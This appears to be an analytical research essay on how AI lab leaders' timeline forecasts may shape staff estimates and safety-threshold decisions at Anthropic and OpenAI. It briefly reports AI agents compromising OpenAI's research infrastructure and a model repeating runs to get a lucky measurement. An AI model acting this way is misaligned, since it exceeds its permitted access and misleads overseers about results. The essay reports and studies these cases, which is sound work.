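Many listed companies announce the profit they expect before they report it, which investors call earnings guidance. Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of the same profit both before and after the announcement. This supplies what is missing at AI labs, a record of what people thought before they heard the leader. With E for an analyst's earlier forecast, L for management's number and S for the revised forecast, the earlier formula gives the weight on management directly:

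w = (S − E) / (L − E)

If an analyst expected $1.20 a share, management says $1.00 and the analyst moves to $1.04, then w is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8. (These numbers are invented, and an analyst who learned something else on the same day would distort the result.)

Analysts usually respond to company guidance within days. Julie Cotter, Irem Tuna and Peter Wysocki found in 2006 that analysts reacted quickly to guidance and were more likely to settle on a forecast the company could meet or beat when it gave guidance. In 1996 Patricia Williams found that analysts responded more strongly to managers whose previous forecast had proved useful.

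Analysts generally become more accurate when they move their forecasts towards management's. Gregory Waymire showed in 1986 that analysts' forecasts were more accurate after a management forecast than before it, as one would expect if managers know more about their own companies. But Amy Hutton, Lian Fen Lee and Susan Shu found in 2012 that managers were more accurate than analysts when profits depended on decisions that outsiders could not easily foresee, and less accurate when profits followed the wider economy. By analogy, a lab's chief executive deserves more deference about her own lab's next training run than about how quickly AI will change the labour market.

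Analysts can also give a company's guidance too much weight. In 2010 Mei Feng and Sarah McVay found signs that they did so when their employers hoped to win business from the company. Managers like to announce results that beat expectations. In 2004 Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Wysocki described how analysts' forecasts tended to start the year too high and finish slightly too low, which left companies with a target they could beat.

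The direction of the bias depends on what the leader wants from the forecast. A finance chief wants a low earnings forecast a month before results. The chief executive of an AI lab may want an early date for powerful AI when raising money, and a low estimate of its risk when facing regulators. Lab staff could also have stronger reasons than outside analysts to agree with their leaders, because managers can't fire the analysts.

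### How soon the estimates met reality

The four cases differ in how quickly people found out whether they were right:

| Case | Time until a test | What happened to the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Every flight, but only a loss was decisive | NASA accepted more damage as shuttles came back safely |
| Iraq | A few months | The agencies held to their estimate until after the invasion |
| Google's markets | Up to three months | Optimism disappeared within two and a half years |
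| Earnings guidance | Usually weeks or months | Accuracy improved, but forecasts often ended slightly low |

Frequent tests did little for NASA because a safe flight carried so little information. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was:

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

If the risk of failure was 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of 24 successes in a row was almost exactly 1. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have given management's figure a probability of only 1/1.79, or 56 per cent, after those 24 successes. The erosion of the O-rings was much better evidence, and NASA had explained it away. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* connects the loss of Columbia in 2003 to the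 same habit of accepting anomalies.

The agencies working on Iraq had much clearer feedback and did not use it. UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and reported no sign of a revived weapons programme. Analysts attributed the lack of evidence to Iraqi concealment. FPRI adds that revising a published estimate would have meant admitting the error in public. Even after the war, the CIA's weapons centre "actively discouraged analysts from investigating errors", according to the commission's findings as reported by OnTheIssues.

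Google's traders quickly learned whether their forecasts were right and had a small personal stake in the result, and bad forecasters could stop trading without embarrassment. Stock analysts learn about as quickly, but their error persists because a forecast that is slightly too low suits both them and the managers. Feedback seems to reduce bias when it is prompt and clear and the forecaster gains by being right. Four cases can't establish this, particularly since investigators studied Challenger and Iraq because they had gone so badly wrong.

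Some forecasts at AI labs resemble Google's, because staff who predict a model's coding score for next quarter soon learn how accurate they were. Estimates of catastrophic risk are closer to NASA's, since each release that goes well is weak evidence that the next one will. A third kind, such as a prediction that research will be automated by 2028, is tested only once, whereas Google's traders had ten quarters to learn from their mistakes. A lab could also make the result unclear by changing what counts as automated, much as NASA did with its cracked blades.

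## When a leader's prediction becomes the company's position or target

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that "powerful AI" might do, and in passing he guessed when it could arrive. By March 2025 his company had adopted the guess. Anthropic (2025) used it in a submission to the White House's science office, which was drawing up a national AI plan, and Anthropic used it again in a blog post about the submission. Amodei has since returned to the date in two more essays, *The Adolescence of Technology* and *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The wording kept changing:

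| Date | Document | When powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | It "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer |
| March 2025 | Submission to the White House | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | Blog post about the submission | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | It "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off |
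| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | It is likely if AI keeps improving with computing power for "a year or two longer" |

In March 2025, Anthropic restated Amodei's prediction with less uncertainty than he had expressed. His essay gave the earliest date he thought possible and allowed for a much later one. Anthropic's submission kept "could" but left out the possibility of a much later date. Its blog post replaced "could" with "we expect" and attributed the prediction to Amodei's essay. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out in November 2025 that the essay had not made that prediction.

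Amodei may have grown more confident over the winter, and Anthropic cited its newest model as further evidence that powerful AI would come soon. That could explain why the submission is firmer than the essay, but not why the blog post is firmer than the submission, since Anthropic wrote both in the same month. Perhaps someone was only shortening a sentence for the web. The submission also contains one unhedged claim, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt reads that as a probability of perhaps 80 per cent that it will be built by then.

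The definition became slightly easier to meet as the date became firmer. In the essay, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and the computers that trained it can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the submission, Anthropic listed abilities "matching or exceeding" a Nobel winner's but not speed or copies, though it kept Amodei's phrase about a country of geniuses in a datacentre. A model that merely matched Nobel winners and worked at human speed would meet only the later definition, though Greenblatt thinks the two descriptions are similar enough to treat as one.

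The change from "I think" to "we expect" may have mattered more to staff than the predicted date. In late 2024, an Anthropic evaluator who privately expected powerful AI in 2032 would have disagreed with a sentence in an essay. By the following spring, they would have disagreed with what the company had told the government, although Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic whose timelines were as short as the company's. If people shade their answers to suit their employer, they had more reason to do so after March. This is an inference, because Anthropic has not published staff estimates from before and after the change.

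As of November 2025, Greenblatt knew of no AI company other than Anthropic with official timelines, so the dates that Google DeepMind's founders gave in interviews were apparently still their own predictions, not the company's position. The lab's safety papers may still use those dates as working assumptions, which would give the dates some of the authority of an official position.

What a leader says in public does not always become company practice. Amodei has called for slower progress in AI capabilities, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. He may have meant that all the labs should slow down together.

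### Testing Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic didn't say what would make its forecast false, so Greenblatt wrote a test. He inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI could do three kinds of work with virtually no human help: AI research and development, the remote part of scientific research in most relevant fields, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would call the forecast false. He gave it a 6 per cent chance of coming true, and assumed that Anthropic had a probability of about 50 per cent in mind.

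He also wanted some way of checking it sooner. He took the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario, compressed it to about 60 per cent of its length so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027, and read off what would have to happen on the way. The speed-up below is for research engineers only, and means that AI helps the company as much as if those engineers did everything that many times faster:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do by itself |
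|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not comparable | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not comparable | Virtually all AI research and development |

Greenblatt himself expected progress to be three or four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like the row for March.

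The deadline is still seven months away, but AI appears to be well behind this schedule. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without human intervention, 35 per cent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Under the schedule, AI would usually have been completing tasks of many months by then. OpenAI's figures are a rough guide to Anthropic's progress, since Anthropic may have better models in house. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) of the research group Epoch AI answered no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

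On the other hand, progress has been faster than Greenblatt expected, as METR's estimate for Anthropic showed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The AI Futures Project now thinks its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone will probably be reached in 2027, and Greenblatt considers powerful AI only somewhat more advanced than that. Anthropic's forecast therefore looks less eccentric than it did a year ago, though for it to come true, AI research would probably still have to be almost fully automated by the summer.

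Greenblatt had written in advance that if progress fell between his expectations and the schedule, he would shorten his own timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen its timelines.

Amodei may already have moved his prediction later. In October 2024 he thought the earliest possible date was about fifteen months away. In June 2026 he wrote of another year or two, which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. The two statements are not quite comparable, because the later one described what was likely if current trends held rather than the earliest possibility. Still, an employee who relied on the blog post's "late 2026 or early 2027" would have a firmer and earlier date than the chief executive now gives.

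### Forecasts and targets

OpenAI's leaders have described the status of the company's dates in several ways. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave September 2026 as the date for an AI research intern and March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher. Pachocki called these "internal goals". Altman called them "plausible", later spoke of "a realistic shot" at the research intern, and warned: "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." A reporter at The Information referred to Pachocki's "very specific prediction". Greenblatt could not tell how much the 2028 date was a prediction and how much it was an ambitious goal.

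A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, and a forecaster who gets bad news should change it. A target is a result people are trying to achieve, so when they get bad news they may reasonably keep the date and work harder. A company can also sensibly adopt a target it will probably miss, if trying for it gets more done than aiming lower.

A target date therefore reveals little about when its authors expect success unless they say how ambitious it is. Suppose an OpenAI engineer's uncertainty about the automated researcher follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of four years. If the company sets targets that it has a 30 per cent chance of meeting, March 2028 lies 0.52 standard deviations before the median:

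median ≈ March 2028 + 0.52 × 4 years ≈ April 2030

If it instead sets targets that it has a 65 per cent chance of meeting, March 2028 lies 0.39 standard deviations after the median:

median ≈ March 2028 − 0.39 × 4 years ≈ September 2026

The same target is compatible with medians three and a half years apart.

A company can also make a forecast come true by putting more people on the work. Suppose building an AI research intern takes 600 person-years. A team of 200 would need three years and a team of 300 would need two. A chief executive who predicts two years and then adds 100 people to the team of 200 will be right, even if an engineer's forecast of three years was correct for the original team. Research rarely divides this neatly, and adding people doesn't guarantee a solution to an unsolved scientific problem. Still, OpenAI did direct its research towards the dates, which Altman called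 the core thrust of its research programme. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the automated researcher was the company's "North Star", and that the company was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability to build it.

Staff should take a leader's plans into account when they forecast, so it is reasonable for their estimates to move somewhat towards her date. But they shouldn't treat a goal met through effort as proof that she forecasts well in general. A leader can meet a goal by moving 100 people onto a project and still misjudge a risk that the project creates. Both of OpenAI's dated research goals were for capabilities. Pachocki hoped that the systems would also speed up alignment research, but he set no month for solving alignment, and in September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it did not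 yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

### How OpenAI judged its research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". The technology site Gear Live, in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026), correctly objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

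When Pachocki announced the goal, he described interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power. By March 2026, according to Heaven, the intern was a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September announcement, described it as a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Part of this definition therefore predated the deadline, and most people would assume that an intern takes direction. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, so one that completed only one such task in ten could arguably meet it.

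The measurements came mostly from OpenAI's own records. The company calculated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by adding up how long agents ran. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI used another AI agent to classify whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

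Success rates generally rose between January and July. People had to step in on most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded, so agents must have completed fewer than half of the classified tasks of that length by themselves, even if every one eventually succeeded. The figure also covers only tasks of up to a day, while the definition includes tasks of several days.

With the numbers OpenAI published in November, as EconoTimes reports them, the verdict depends heavily on the definition:

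| What a research intern has to do | Did OpenAI's agents qualify? |
|---|---|
| Carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, some lasting a few days | Yes, by OpenAI's measurements |
| Finish most two-to-four-hour tasks with no human help | Nearly: 46 per cent in October, up from 23 in March |
| Finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks with no human help | No: 35 per cent in October, up from 13 in March |
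| Meaningfully accelerate OpenAI's researchers | Probably, but partly on the researchers' own impression |

Agents' success also varies by task. OpenAI put their success rate at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

A company that can choose its definition late has a large advantage. Suppose there are five reasonable definitions of a research intern and a system has a 30 per cent chance of meeting each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it meets at least one is:

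1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent

Real definitions overlap, so the true advantage would be smaller. It also doesn't require anyone at the company to be dishonest, because people who have spent a year on a goal will naturally find the definition they have met more sensible than the one they haven't.

The last row of the table bears most directly on a leader's influence. OpenAI warned that its figures for code and experiments are easy to measure but hard to interpret, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them. It called its findings on whether agents are accelerating research "consistent with the broader impression many of us have internally". Altman and Pachocki had been telling those same people for almost a year to expect an intern in September that would accelerate research. A leader's prediction could influence this kind of judgement, and OpenAI used it to interpret its figures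 for code and experiments. The impression may well be correct, though, since the researchers use the agents all day.

Press coverage of the results dropped some of the caution. Kahn opened his Fortune report by describing 3.1 days of agent effort as more than three days of research "output". He also wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, whereas OpenAI had said that attendance fell for several teams and one stopped holding them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully explained that the ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An employee who reads the coverage instead of the original could easily form a higher estimate than the company's own.

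Some evidence suggests that the deadline did not override everything else. On 20 July, seven weeks before the announcement, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra again because of the model's possible hacking ability. The following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training runs OpenAI analysed, although researchers moved about 85 per cent of the freed computing to other models. The pauses may have only slightly slowed progress towards the September goal, which didn't depend on finishing any particular model.

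### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Amodei made a forecast with a much shorter deadline. He thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examines what happened to the claim.

Six months later, at the deadline, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". Over seven months, the claim had narrowed from code in general to code at Anthropic and some partners, and then to code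 written by many of Anthropic's teams.

Greenblatt, who had spoken privately to Anthropic employees, thought even the October version was overstated. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90 per cent. The share was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50 if all useful code was counted, including scripts that people run once and throw away. He expected the company to reach 90 per cent on a reasonable definition between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the original forecast.

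Greenblatt recounts that at The Curve, a conference, an Anthropic employee gave the same figure as Amodei, saying that AI wrote 90 per cent of the company's code. Greenblatt came to think this was plainly false for the company as a whole. The employee may have picked up the number from Amodei, but could equally have worked on one of the teams where it was true, or have been counting throwaway scripts. A single remark isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

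As a miss, it was a modest one. Greenblatt interprets Amodei as having given about 65 per cent to success within six months, and so 35 per cent to failure. If a sceptic had given failure 85 per cent (an invented figure), the sceptic's advantage would be:

log₂(0.85 / 0.35) ≈ 1.3 bits

That fits Greenblatt's own estimate that he would have won a little over one bit. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour the sceptic by about 2.4 to 1, which is far from enough reason to ignore Amodei. Greenblatt was more worried that Amodei had called the forecast true instead of admitting it was wrong.

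In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models now write "most of the code at major AI companies", without giving a percentage. The 90 per cent figure may well be right by now at Anthropic, but "most" could also mean 60 per cent, and it is less than the "essentially all" he had thought possible by March.

Even an exact share would be a poor measure of progress. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of an engineer's week and AI takes over 90 per cent of the writing. The engineer's work then speeds up by:

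1 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 1.6 times

Greenblatt guessed at a gain of less than 2 times for engineers, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader replied that they would be surprised by a gain below 4 times, because good teams review the code they merge. By the arithmetic above, a gain of 4 times would require engineers to spend 83 per cent of their week writing code.

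A deliberate effort to use AI can also raise the share of AI-written code with little gain in output. Greenblatt notes that staff may use AI for as much of their coding as possible just to learn how, or to test the company's own product. A lab that tracks this share because its chief executive made a forecast about it may reach the predicted share and learn little about how close it is to automating research.

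### What published goals allow outsiders to check

A lab that keeps its goals private avoids this criticism, but its staff may feel just as much pressure to agree with those goals. Gear Live could challenge OpenAI's claim in detail only because OpenAI had published the definition, the intervention rate and its own doubts. Greenblatt says Anthropic deserves some credit for making predictions at all. He worried that his criticism of the coding forecast would lead chief executives to stop making them, and promised to go out of his way to praise any who make meaningful short-term predictions. OpenAI argues that governments should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

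This is a good reply for dates, because nobody can now change the March 2028 date without outsiders noticing. It works less well for definitions and measurements, because outsiders can't inspect the sessions that OpenAI's agent classified or count the lines of code that Anthropic merges. Publishing a number also gives leaders a reason to defend it, as Rovner argued about politicians who commit themselves before a sceptical public. Amodei's "absolutely true" may be a small example of this.

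Greenblatt asks for forecasts that look 3 to 12 months ahead and have clear rules for deciding the outcome. He wants them to cover things that matter more than lines of code, such as which engineering tasks AI can do alone and how much it speeds up a lab's engineers. He trusts precise figures in a system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model, more than a chief executive's remarks on stage, because more people check the figures.

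OpenAI could still apply this to its next goal. In October 2025 Altman said it was more useful to name a goal and "define what that means" than to argue about AGI. Pachocki described the automated researcher as a system that delivers larger research projects autonomously. OpenAI has until March 2028 to say how large the projects must be, how often the system must succeed and who will check. Those answers will be more useful if OpenAI gives them before it has the results.

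## Staff surveys that inform capability and risk decisions

Twice in early 2026, Anthropic asked fewer than twenty employees what a model could do and used their answers to help decide whether it had crossed a capability threshold. Crossing a threshold can change the safeguards a model needs, so a mistake here is more serious than an overly generous definition of a research intern, which mainly risked embarrassing OpenAI. These two surveys are the closest documented evidence of staff estimates informing a safety decision.

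### Who decides

At Anthropic, specialists write up what a new model can do, and colleagues comment on the draft. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's safety policy, then makes "the ultimate determination", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In November 2026 the officer was Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

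Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the lab's plan for responding to a dangerous capability goes to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder who has long made public forecasts about AGI, led that council in 2025.

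A leader can therefore change the outcome by reading the same evidence differently, even if nobody's estimate changes. Staff estimates still limit what a leader can plausibly conclude, and they matter more than they used to. Anthropic once ruled out dangerous research abilities because its models failed automated tasks. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could match four and eight hours of expert work on all of those tasks that Anthropic still reported. The company acknowledged that its judgements of what models can do "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results".

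### Sixteen employees and one question

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, especially research on AI itself. It argued that a model that couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic was far from automating a whole field. Since the model had passed most of the relevant tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

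METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next:

1. Eleven people chose the lowest option, which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five chose something higher.
2. Anthropic sent direct messages to the five, asking them to clarify. It did not do the same with the eleven.
3. Anthropic concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
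4. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.
5. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In Anthropic's view this person "was clearly answering something different".

METR objected to the fourth step. It wrote that an accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR published its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct this.

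Even fifteen sincere answers of "below 50 per cent" rule out very little, because someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to choose the same option as someone who thought it was 49 per cent. Anthropic would have recorded the same result if everyone had privately thought there was a 40 per cent chance of being able to replace junior researchers by the spring, even though a chance that high would have been startling. METR called this a significant problem and suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

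The wording may also have discouraged high answers. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL 4 was the company's name for a stricter level of safeguards. Anthropic told employees in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in. The key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought that this label, which in effect gave staff the company's expectation just before they answered, might anchor them towards understating the model. Nobody gave a second group a neutral version, so it is unknown how much the wording mattered. METR classed it as a minor issue, along with the small sample.

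METR was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to play down a risk in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It said it had no reason to think the messages had put strong pressure on anyone in this case, though it saw only summaries of them.

Checking only one side's answers can distort a result even when nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four people had misread the question, two who gave high answers and two who gave low ones. The correct number of high answers would be:

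5 − 2 + 2 = 5

If Anthropic questioned only the five, it would find the first two mistakes, miss the others, and count three. Following up with all 16 people, or a random selection of them, would have avoided this.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey, although he did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

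METR also objected to the reasoning that linked the survey to the risk. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction of research, progress might speed up enormously even though the model could not replace any researcher completely. Employees could answer the survey question accurately without their answers revealing this acceleration.

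METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of other evidence. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field. Anthropic also privately showed METR examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it. The survey's conclusion was apparently right, but the summary of its results would probably have been much the same if the risk had been considerably higher.

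### The same question about a stronger model

Two months later, Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview, which it considered a striking leap beyond Opus 4.6. One thought the company already had a full replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought there was a 50 per cent chance it would have one after three more months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic did not question them further this time, though it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

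The share of high first answers hardly changed between the two models, from 5 out of 16 (31 per cent) for Opus 4.6 to at most 5 out of 18 (28 per cent) for Mythos Preview. Samples this small can easily hide a real difference, and the questions may not have been identical. Employees may also have raised their standard. As AI takes over the simpler parts of a junior researcher's job, people may come to define the job as the parts AI still can't do. If so, employees could keep giving reassuring answers in surveys like this for quite a while after the models' capabilities had become a concern.

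Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The survey was only a supporting reason. Anthropic describes the decision as a qualitative judgement that the Responsible Scaling Officer made after talking to employees and watching how they worked, and admits that its basis is hard to show to outsiders. The employees presumably knew they were talking to the person who would decide.

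Anthropic published some of the model's failures to make the judgement easier to check. In one, Mythos Preview finished making a user's program run faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a lucky measurement. The example is more useful than another opinion because readers can see why they wouldn't want a colleague to do this.

Anthropic also investigated several early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Here too, the company investigated only claims of success, not claims that the model had contributed little, and it acknowledged that this introduced some selection bias.

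### Four times as productive, but less than twice as fast

In the same system card, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The average was a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers. Yet Anthropic estimated that the model made its overall progress less than twice as fast. The difference mattered because Anthropic's threshold was roughly the point at which AI compresses two years of progress into one.

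The two figures can both be right, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and making people faster doesn't supply more of it. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise by about another factor of ten, to roughly 40 times, before overall progress doubled.

Ryan Greenblatt objected to both numbers in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. His first complaint was that nobody outside could tell what "productivity" meant. He distinguishes several kinds of uplift, which appear here with two others that Anthropic has published:

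| Measure of uplift | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | AI's help against having everyone do everything faster, including meetings and thinking, without AI |
| Parallel labour acceleration | AI's help against having more employees of the same kind, without AI |
| Current work acceleration | The time last week's work took against the time it would have taken without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | AI's part of some output, such as lines of code, against people's part |
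| Code output | Code merged per engineer now against an earlier year |
| Overall progress | How fast the company's models improve against an earlier rate |

How much AI speeds up a person's work and how much value it adds can differ greatly, even in the same week. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken her a day by hand. AI made her about eight times faster at that task. But if the chart was barely useful and she would never have built it without AI, she gained almost nothing of value.

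Greenblatt's best guess for serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55 times, and he believed that well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe it was really 4, his median for the Automated Coder, a milestone the AI Futures Project also forecasts, would move from four years away to about 1.3. Anthropic did not say whether the number it published was radical news or a casual impression, and it gave almost no detail about the survey. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

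His second objection concerned the estimate that overall progress would double only at 40 times. Greenblatt assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs. He also assumes that faster researchers speed up algorithmic progress by less than their own acceleration, because their experiments still compete for the same computing power. With L for serial labour acceleration and b for the weight on labour:

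overall progress = (2/3) × Lᵇ + 1/3

Greenblatt's central value for b is 0.55, so making staff four times faster would make overall progress about 1.8 times faster. He also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Weight on labour, b | Overall progress if staff are 4 times faster | Staff acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
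| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

In this formula, Anthropic's figure of 40 corresponds to a weight of about 0.25, which is below Greenblatt's range. A weight at the top of his range would have put Mythos Preview over the threshold if the staff's answers were taken literally. Anthropic said it had used its best estimates of this relationship but did not publish them. Greenblatt suggested another explanation: the survey mostly captured general enthusiasm, and Anthropic was predicting what the same survey would show by the time progress had doubled.

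This weight is also an internal estimate, and an unusually influential one, because a modest change in it can decide whether a model counts as crossing the threshold. Perhaps only a few people choose it, and they can't easily check it. For understanding whether a leader's views affect a lab's safety decisions, knowing who chose the weight is at least as useful as knowing how 130 people answered a poll.

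Anthropic's records of its code point to a figure between Greenblatt's and the staff's. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, which it called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked in a personal note what this would mean for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

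8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

Kwa settled on about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same job and people may write more code that barely matters. His note covers a period after the Mythos survey, so part of the gap between his figure and Greenblatt's 1.55 could be real improvement.

### How well people judge their own speed

METR had reason to be suspicious of self-reports. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided which of their tasks they could use AI for. As Kwa recounts, the developers thought that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took around 120, and they believed it had taken about 80. They therefore overstated their speed by a factor of:

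120 / 80 = 1.5

If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported 4 times would be about 2.7 times, but there is no particular reason to expect the same factor. Kwa thinks the developers' mistake came partly from inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share, and the models have improved a great deal since then. He also points out that METR later couldn't run a similar trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI had become really useful to them, but it also removed the best check on their own estimates of how useful it was.

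Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. Some questions asked about speed, or how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Others asked about value, or how much more their work was worth with AI. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. Someone could therefore roughly double the reported figure by asking about speed instead of value. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents gave inflated answers because they were thinking about the tasks they now do with AI, many of which they would otherwise have skipped.

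Seven people in METR's survey gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. METR could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. They were also the most familiar with the 2025 trial, so METR suggests that they may have learned to correct for a real bias, or that they may be relying too heavily on a well-known result from their own employer. They may also do different work, or be less able to switch to tasks that AI does well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

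METR's case closely parallels the question of whether leaders' predictions influence staff. METR was publicly associated with a sceptical finding about AI productivity, and its employees' own estimates also tended to be sceptical. METR had full access to the people and the data but could not tell whether its staff were better informed or unduly influenced. The possible influence was a research result rather than a leader's prediction, and it would have lowered estimates rather than raised them, but an AI lab that found its employees unusually optimistic would have the same difficulty.

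METR advises labs to define their questions more carefully, ask about value and survey larger groups. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may give less biased answers than individual workers. That may be true for productivity, but asking managers about timelines could increase bias, since they hear more from the chief executive and probably have more reason to agree.

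### METR's estimate, and a threshold of two

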